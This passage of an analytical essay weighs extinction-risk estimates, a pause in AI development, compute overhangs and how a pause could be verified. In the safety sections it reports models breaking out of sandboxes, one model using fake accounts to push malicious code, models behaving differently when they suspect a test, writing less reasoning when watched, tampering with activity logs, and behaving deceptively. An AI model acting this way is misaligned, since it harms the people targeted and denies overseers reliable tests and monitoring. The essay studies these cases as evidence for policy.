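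The complaint returned in September 2026, when Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety fears had "completely hijacked popular discourse" and that this had happened at least once a year since the pause letter. Sinha thinks utopian hype and panic about rogue machines both depend on misleading metaphors. Politicians can use the idea of an all-powerful AI to argue for racing as easily as for stopping. Shortly before Sinha wrote, for example, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

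Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how much participants worried about different dangers.

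Participants who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This is evidence against the claim that extinction stories distract people from present harms. Participants overall worried much more about those harms than about catastrophe.

The researchers do not seem to have hoped to vindicate the doomsayers. Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but calls that phrase obnoxious. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

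That caution is appropriate, because the experiments tested only part of what the critics fear. People can say in a survey that they are very worried about everything, but legislatures have limited time, newspapers have limited front-page space, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence can't spend the same money studying biased hiring software. Lawmakers may therefore attend to only one kind of danger even if the public can keep both in mind. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not of several years of them.

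People who campaign about extinction have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings centred on existential risk had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Government actions in 2026 offer mixed evidence for the critics' view. The White House accord covers hacking and biological and chemical risks but not discrimination or unemployment, as the critics would have predicted. But an administration that disliked regulation might have ignored those problems anyway, and Bernie Sanders's bills deal with electricity prices as well as superintelligence.

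## Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Legislators have to decide how much attention extinction deserves relative to electricity prices and biased software, and a probability seems a natural basis for that decision. After Evan Hubinger's post, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called p(doom) "a gut-level question for lawmakers". A 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade would make AI a higher priority than almost anything else a government does, while a one-in-a-million chance would put it well below road safety.

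Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can tell which estimate is closer to the truth. They explained why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 post on their blog, AI as Normal Technology. They don't mind people making such forecasts or companies using them, but they object to governments restricting what people may do because of a number that nobody can justify to the people those restrictions burden.

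### Where a probability could come from

An insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Researchers have tried substitutes, including extinct animal species and the industrial revolution, but these don't show whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the people AI has already killed wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this count would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would apply only to current AI.

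A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation, yet scientists can estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can measure how quickly the frequency falls as the size rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The risk from AI depends on how the technology develops and how people govern it, and there is no accepted theory of either. Some forecasters estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain's. Even if that estimate were exactly right, it would not show whether people could control such an AI.

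The estimates rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Results from the 2022 forecasting tournament give their view some support. A quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the figure that the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave. The forecasters' written reasons provided little basis for calculating a probability. One argument was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

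### Why waiting for results does not help

Weather forecasters use judgement too, and people trust them because anyone can check their results. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a certain kind of accident at 1% each time, and another puts it at 10%. If the true risk is 1%, 30 independent cases would pass without an accident 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). If it is 10%, they would do so only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Thirty cases without an accident would therefore favour the first forecaster by about 17 to 1.

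Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a series of outcomes, because nobody would be left to check them after an extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over some period at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If humanity survives the period, that favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, since the forecasters had given survival a 99% and a 90% chance. Someone who started out equally confident in the two estimates would end up 52% confident in the lower one.

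Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other subjects would not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks, which they call "simply empirically undetectable". They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as ten thousand times what it is. They calculate that, if the events range evenly from impossible to certain, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts before F was 95% likely to have the better score under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts.

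This is too strong, because the figure of a hundred million assumes that F and G forecast different events, so luck in which events each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would do. The conclusion about extinction still holds for a simpler reason, which is that nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts of rare AI disasters, and skill at predicting rare bank failures might not carry over to superintelligence.

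They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who calls something impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a number near the top of the plausible range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range. The average is also the right number to use for a single decision, so the scoring rule is a weak reason to think the estimates are inflated.

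### The response to Hubinger's 10%

Narayanan and Kapoor could have repeated these arguments in September 2026 in response to Hubinger's figure. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) has the subheading "Princeton researchers respond", but reports that they "didn't respond to the 10% figure directly". They had instead published a 13,000-word essay on that summer's attacks.

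The essay still suggests how Kapoor and Narayanan would answer. They write that AI safety researchers treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because the researchers assume "an endless list of risks". They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and defend against each. They would increase funding for control (methods that limit what an AI system can do even if its goals are wrong) before increasing it for alignment, and would make companies liable for what their agents do. A government could adopt all of these policies without deciding whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

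Shendruk (2026) attacked the number directly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complaining that the 10% "sounds scientific" and adds authority to "an otherwise wild claim". This fairly describes how many readers took it. But the article also misstates the figure as the chance that AI will destroy everyone by 2030, a few lines after quoting Hubinger's actual words, "within the next decade".

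### Acting without a frequency

Governments have often acted on the risk of events that had never happened. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, although there were no past nuclear wars between nuclear powers from which to estimate the probability of one. Hickman (2024), who disclosed working for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman claims that one benefit is accountability, because people can later check who tends to be right about AI progress. A statement that AI is "a serious concern" is too vague to check in this way.

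A hotline costs little and restricts nobody, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about measures such as banning open models. They argue that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". That principle doesn't seem to settle the matter, because the belief that superintelligence will be safe is also controversial, and the people exposed to the danger haven't agreed to rely on it.

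Officials who refuse to name a number still have to judge the risk. If a government will normally spend $10 million to prevent one expected death, a safety measure that would cost Americans $10 billion is worth buying if it prevents at least 1,000 expected deaths. In a country of 340 million people, that means reducing the risk of extinction by about three in a million. An official who rejects the measure solely because it is too expensive is implicitly judging that it would reduce the risk by less than that.

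Narayanan and Kapoor imply a number of their own. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, they said it was about a thousand times too high for that label. They would apparently apply it only to estimates of about 0.015% or below.

The $10 billion example also shows why they distrust this way of making decisions. If a three-in-a-million chance is enough to justify a measure, nearly any measure can be justified, and nobody can check an estimate that small. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. An official can reasonably refuse to act on a probability of a few in a million, but can't dismiss estimates of 5% or 10% for the same reason, because whether those estimates are right would change almost anyone's decision.

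### How the forecasters have done so far

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers these 38, which include questions about AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

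Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. For advances that did happen, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2024 that if anyone's extinction estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', because trained forecasters tend to do better than specialists. These results do not support preferring superforecasters on AI.

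The experts' lead is easy to exaggerate, however, because the average covers only events that happened. This favors anyone who gave higher probabilities to everything, and a person who had answered 90% to every question would have looked most accurate. The questions also overlap, so a single surprise, that AI was improving faster than people thought, could have produced several of the misses.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a rough idea of how much a mistake about the speed of progress affects estimates of catastrophe. The median expert's figures for 2100 are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Someone who accepts these figures and ignores everything in between would arrive at 2.8% after giving rapid progress a one-in-ten chance, and at 6% after giving it an even chance. The forecasters' record can help with choosing those weights, but it can't show whether the 2%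 and 10% figures are reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI milestones is useful but warn about how the milestones are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The 2026 panel had a similar problem when it asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

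### Disagreement as a reason for caution

A hundredfold disagreement among informed people is a good reason to distrust any one of their numbers. It is a poor reason to behave as if the lowest were right. Take a minister who is 90% confident in the sceptics from the 2023 project, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and 10% confident in the concerned group, who put it at 20%. The minister's own estimate should be

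0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

which is almost 18 times the sceptics' figure. To get down to their level, the minister would have to be nearly certain that the concerned group is wrong, and the forecasters' record on AI doesn't justify that much confidence in anybody.

This method gives extreme estimates a lot of influence. A 1% weight on Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% adds about one percentage point to the result. The minister therefore still has to judge people's arguments before weighting their estimates, and that judgement is as subjective as the estimates themselves.

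Aryeh Englander made the point about uncertainty more simply in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, then called AI Snake Oil. They had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. They wanted policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander thought the policies should also do some good if it is high.

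That is a reasonable demand, and they would find it hard to meet with resilience alone. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but ask for a stronger justification when a restriction rests on harm that hasn't happened yet, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists. There is such an alternative for hacking, but it is not obvious what it would be for a superintelligence that nobody can resist.

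### A risk that depends on what people do

Amodei objects to p(doom) for a different reason, which is that people's choices can change the odds. He has still given an estimate of 10% to 25%, which is consistent with his objection because an overall estimate averages over the choices people might make. But a policymaker most needs to know how the risk depends on those choices, and the average doesn't show that.

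For example, one researcher might expect a 25% chance of extinction if development continues at full speed and a 5% chance if governments slow it down, and think the two scenarios are equally likely. That researcher's p(doom) is 15%. A colleague who puts the risk at 15% in either scenario has the same p(doom) but no reason to support a slowdown.

Nearly all the published figures are overall estimates of this kind. Among the named estimates, only the 70% reported for Marcus Williams of OpenAI assumes a particular policy, namely no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 2026 panel's forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses, but they don't assume a particular policy and already include whatever the panel expects governments to do. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that one of the three governments would restrict a release by 2030.

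One reader of the 2024 essay used asteroids to show how this can mislead. People would probably try to divert a large asteroid if astronomers found one on course for Earth, which lowers the overall chance of extinction. An official who took that low figure as a reason not to act would raise the risk again. Scientists can at least calculate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, as part of making a product that people will buy.

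Forecasters could estimate AI risk with and without a particular law in force, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that probabilities are "entirely useless" for AI risk.

Even then, the question would need careful wording. Governments might slow AI down only after a frightening incident. Suppose the risk after such an incident is 40% and a slowdown cuts it to 30%, while without an incident the risk is 5% and nobody slows down. Forecasters would correctly answer that the risk is 30% if there is a slowdown and 5% if there isn't, and a careless reader would conclude that slowing down raises the risk. Forecasters should instead estimate the risk in the same situation with and without the policy.

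### Large decisions and fine comparisons

Some decisions don't require a precise estimate of the risk. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes joining the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers was less worried than the institute's founder and didn't know how worried to be, but thought the stakes were high enough that many people should be looking into the risk. If mathematicians could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

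That calculation gives the same result whether p(doom) is 2% or 50%. It depends entirely on the 0.1, an assumed figure that nobody could measure afterwards. This uncertainty hardly matters when deciding how a few mathematicians should spend their time, because a reduction a thousand times smaller would still save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

A government can reasonably use these surveys as a basis for spending money on safety research, inspecting AI companies and preparing for a pause. Most of the informed people who have given an estimate do not regard the risk as negligible, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. The measures cost little compared with what is at stake, and most would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small.

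These estimates are not enough to determine whether a new model should wait 60 days or nine months before it helps to build the next one, or whether a year's pause is worthwhile. If a year's delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points for an AI expert who puts it at 12%, well above the break-even figure of 0.76 points for people now alive. By the median AI expert's estimate, the cut would be only 0.3 points, which is too little. No forecasting record shows which estimate is right, and the assumed one-tenth reduction is itself a guess about what safety researchers could do with another year.

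## Whether extra time would make AI safer

With another year, safety researchers could study the faults of existing models, improve the tests for those faults, or have AI systems do some of this work. How much that would help depends on whether lessons from one generation of AI apply to a stronger one. A pause could also end with a jump in capabilities that undid much of the delay.

### What people would do with the time

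Amodei thinks nobody could have made good use of a pause in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

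Researchers studying an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned things that they could not have learned from a model of 2023. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

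Amodei is less convincing about 2023, because a pause could have been used for more than alignment research. That year's letter also called for shared safety protocols and outside auditors, and three years later Amodei was still asking for outside evaluators. His argument could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. He would have to answer that models are now strong enough to show dangerous faults but still too weak for those faults to be fatal, and nobody knows how long that will last.

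In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, compares several ways to use extra time. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so if the problem is hard and they have to solve it without AI help, they will need a very long time. AI systems could do the research much faster, but only if a pause leaves researchers with capable models and enough computing power to run them. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on biology. Copying human brains into software might eventually be quicker, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

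Carlsmith favours AI-run research, the approach OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on. The danger is that a misaligned model would be helping to align its successor. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that this could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

AI speeds up capabilities research as well as safety research, so it doesn't remove the need for extra time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI makes AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. If safety and capabilities research speed up equally, safety gains no ground on capabilities. But if a company paused capabilities work for a year and used AI only to speed up safety research, its safety researchers would do work that would have taken them nearly two years without AI.

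### Would research stall without stronger models?

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that alignment research depends on testing methods on real models. A halt would leave researchers testing their ideas on ageing systems. Nick Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause just before deployment rests on a similar belief, that safety research will speed up once the finished system exists. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports their case more than his. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may also learn little about the models of 2029 from today's.

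Researchers could still study existing models during a ban on training stronger ones, and they are a long way from understanding them. Diminishing returns are a more likely problem, because the easiest discoveries come first. Suppose a year's research on existing models cuts a 20% risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, and each further year achieves half as much as the one before. The yearly gains are then 2 points, 1 point, 0.5 and 0.25. For people now alive, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.76 points to be worthwhile. The third year falls short of that, so under these assumptions the pause should end after two years.

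Someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives would wait longer. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, that other threats such as engineered pandemics pose a 0.1% existential risk each year, and that safe superintelligence would remove it. Delay is then worthwhile for as long as each extra year cuts the AI risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, which in this example is five years. Carlsmith also expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable. The fear that research would stall is therefore a good argument against a halt of decades but a weak one against a halt of a year or two.

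Yudkowsky and Soares would reject all of these figures, since they think tests on weak systems reveal little about one that could defeat humanity.

Some evidence suggests that lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next, though none of it comes from a system that strong. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours with a later model. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, although testers could still bypass every system they tested. But these rules are meant to stop people from misusing a model, and strengthening them doesn't give the model better goals.

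Researchers have also predicted some of the problems that stronger models would bring. In May 2026, AISI described how people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is some evidence that researchers can foresee such problems, but foreseeing this one did not stop it.

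### How a pause could end in a jump

An overhang is unused computing power or know-how that builds up during a pause. Suppose that for two years governments ban training any model more capable than today's best. Researchers keep finding better training methods and chipmakers keep improving their chips, but nobody is allowed to use these advances to build a stronger model. When the ban ends, companies can put two years of improvements into a single training run.

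The size of the jump depends mostly on how fast the methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale of capability and compared their scores with the computation used to train them. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Over two years that makes a factor of 6 × 6 = 36. Chips improve more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, or 1.69 times as much after two. A company that spent the same amount as before the ban could therefore train a model as if it had

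36 × 1.69 ≈ 61

times as much computing power.

In normal times, companies also spend more each year. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and this figure already includes better chips. Multiplying it by the sixfold yearly improvement in methods gives a 30-fold gain a year. A 61-fold jump is thus about 1.2 years of normal progress, so the two-year ban leaves companies only about ten months behind where they would otherwise have been.

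| What continues during a two-year ban | Jump when the ban ends | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research, better chips and growing data centres | 900-fold | 2 years |
| Research and better chips, with no rise in spending | 61-fold | 1.2 years |
| Research only | 36-fold | 1.1 years |
| Slower research (methods improve twofold a year), no new chips | 4-fold | 5 months |

In the top row, companies reach the same level on the same date as they would with no ban, but they don't have the intermediate models from which they might have learned what was going wrong. Whether this is worse than having no ban depends on whether researchers would have learned more from those models than they learned from existing ones in the meantime.

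The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta, and their estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Other estimates are lower, and with threefold gains, the 61-fold jump shrinks to 15-fold. Carlsmith also expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, though AI-run research could speed up improvement.

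A ban on large training runs, rather than on capable models, would have a different weakness, because capabilities would keep rising during the ban. Ho and colleagues estimate that if companies never increased the computation they used, better methods alone would still raise capabilities at a little over half the usual rate. The jump at the end would be smaller, but only because of this rise. To hold capabilities steady, regulators would have to cut the permitted computation by a factor of six every year. Carlsmith suggests limits that tighten over time for this reason.

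Supporters of a pause have two good replies to the overhang argument. The first is that a pause can also cover chip production and research into better methods, as MIRI's draft treaty would, which would reduce the jump towards the bottom row of the table. The second is that the pause can end gradually. If regulators raised the limit threefold every three months and tested the new models at each step, companies would need four steps, or a year, to use up a 61-fold overhang. Carlsmith also imagines restraint as a series of approvals, one for each new level of capability, instead of a single long pause followed by a race.

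Both replies work only if someone keeps control of the pause until it ends. A pause that collapsed because a new government withdrew would release the whole overhang at once. The argument is therefore strongest against a pause that stops only training and has no plan for ending.

### Whether safety work kept up in 2026

Some recent results look very good. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

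But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of scenarios, behaved perfectly in those, and left the sandbox as often as Mythos 5 in the rest, it would leave in 4% × 39% ≈ 1.6% of scenarios overall. That is lower than the rate Anthropic measured, although the model would be no safer than Mythos 5 outside tests.

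That worst case is probably too pessimistic, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's audits, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 was less affected by this awareness but did about as well, which suggests that better training partly explains these low rates.

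Experts disagree about how much safer extra time would make AI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI differ on whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed they were being tested.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened when Mythos 5 decided that its victims were simulated. cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought nothing was real. That seems right, because misbehaviour in a test still shows that the model can go wrong. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since the model may only have recognised the test.

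OpenAI has run into similar problems. It says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and adapt their answers (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). It also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was significantly harder to monitor, and that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching (Ifeng, 2026). Some agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

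Besides tests, OpenAI's checks include monitoring models during training and internal use, and sending AI agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring. This is sensible, but it depends on monitoring, which is getting harder. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

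Better behaviour may not mean lower risk either, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a model misbehaves a twelfth as often but does twenty times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by two thirds. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic describing Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as its best-aligned so far on almost every measure, but also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on reducing risks. By November it rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low", which Mowshowitz tentatively accepts.

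Anthropic seems to have become better at getting its models to behave well in tests, while companies and outside evaluators have become less able to tell what that behaviour means. In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk.

Extra time would help with some of this, as AISI found when it paused part of its own work. After the July incident, it stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designed the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI knew what to fix, and most of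 the fixes were ordinary computer security. Nobody can yet write a similar list for superintelligence, and Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it.

### Which findings would favour which policy

The case for continuing at full speed would be strong if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test, if outside evaluators confirmed this in ordinary use, and if improvements in one generation lasted into the next. The low rate of sandbox violations in both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is some early evidence that improvements last. Developers could also publish how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, as cheema asks.

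Slowing down makes more sense if researchers can fix faults within months but stronger models arrive before anyone has checked the fixes. The evidence from 2026 fits this description best. If a year of slower progress brought no measurable improvement in alignment or monitoring, the description would fit less well, and supporters of pacing would have to explain why a second year would be different.

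Justifying a temporary halt would require stronger evidence of danger, such as a fix that worked on one generation of models but failed badly on the next, or a serious fault that a model had hidden from its evaluators and they found only by luck. It would also require signs that research on existing models was still producing results. If fixes kept failing from one generation to the next, Yudkowsky and Soares would seem right that weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones. A year or two would then be far too short, and a halt would have to last until somebody found a different way to make AI safe.

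## Whether a pause could be verified and enforced

A pause gives safety researchers more time only if the developers it covers actually stop. Companies and countries alike have a reason to continue if they expect the others to.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between slowing down and racing. The table shows invented scores for each pair of choices, with A's score first. A higher score means a better result for that developer.

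| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets nothing, because its rival takes the lead and the danger remains, while the rival gets 8. If p is the probability that B slows down, slowing down is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). A should therefore slow down only if p is above two thirds.

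In this version neither side gains by cheating, so inspectors only have to reassure them. The problem is harder if a developer would rather win than share in a slowdown. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, A does better by racing whatever B does, so an agreement needs a penalty for cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability q, and the other side then goes back to racing, which leaves the cheater with 4. Cheating is worth 12(1 − q) + 4q, which is less than the 10 from keeping the agreement if q is above a quarter, so fairly poor inspection would be enough. But if a secret lead were worth 50, because the winner could dominate everyone else, inspectors would have to catch cheating at least 87% of the time.

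The value of a lead in AI depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, has no reason to want to build it first. Governments that think it would probably obey them have a strong reason to build it first, so an agreement would have to restrain them.

### What companies have done alone

When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the outcome in the table where A slows down alone. Amodei's remaining promise to stop depends on what Anthropic believes about safety, so competitors cannot verify it.

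OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In September, OpenAI also temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

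So a company will sometimes stop even if its competitors don't. But these were short delays to fix known faults, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Even a company that cares only about sales has reason to fix a model that deceives its users. The delays don't show that a company would stop for a year while its competitors continued.

Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which competition also makes companies more careful. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that burden a company less than losing good staff would, but a long pause would be a much greater burden.

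### Why companies cannot simply agree

Competitors could promise one another to slow down, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to delay better products looks a lot like one. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defense. In the 1970s a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that it could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

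A court might see an AI slowdown differently, since the companies would still compete on everything else. It would also be safer for each company to adopt a limit by itself, or for them to lobby together for a law that binds them all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says laboratories "could individually use" the common limits OpenAI proposes, but Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on them. The White House accord encourages its signers to set standards together, but a voluntary accord can't exempt anyone from a statute. Congress could grant an exemption, and a law would also bind companies that refused to sign a voluntary agreement.

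### Limits on training runs

Proposed laws would usually limit the amount of computation used to train a model. MIRI researcher Peter Barnett (2025) describes thresholds above which developers would have to report a training run, accept monitoring or not train at all. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who took part in the 2023 forum debate.) Large runs need thousands of expensive chips, so governments have some chance of finding them.

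Fixed compute thresholds become less effective as training methods become more efficient. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer. A ban on training above that level, which is the threshold in California's frontier AI law, would have allowed most of the year's Claude models.

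A limit on training runs would also not restrict most research. The research group Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at all three. Companies at the frontier have to spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work, and they could continue those experiments under a cap on large runs.

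An inspector can't tell from outside a data center what its chips are doing. At 40% of its rated speed, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in three months, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of them for that long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. A satellite could find the buildings, but an inspector would have to check the company's records to know whether 2% of its chips were training a forbidden model.

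### Accounting for every chip

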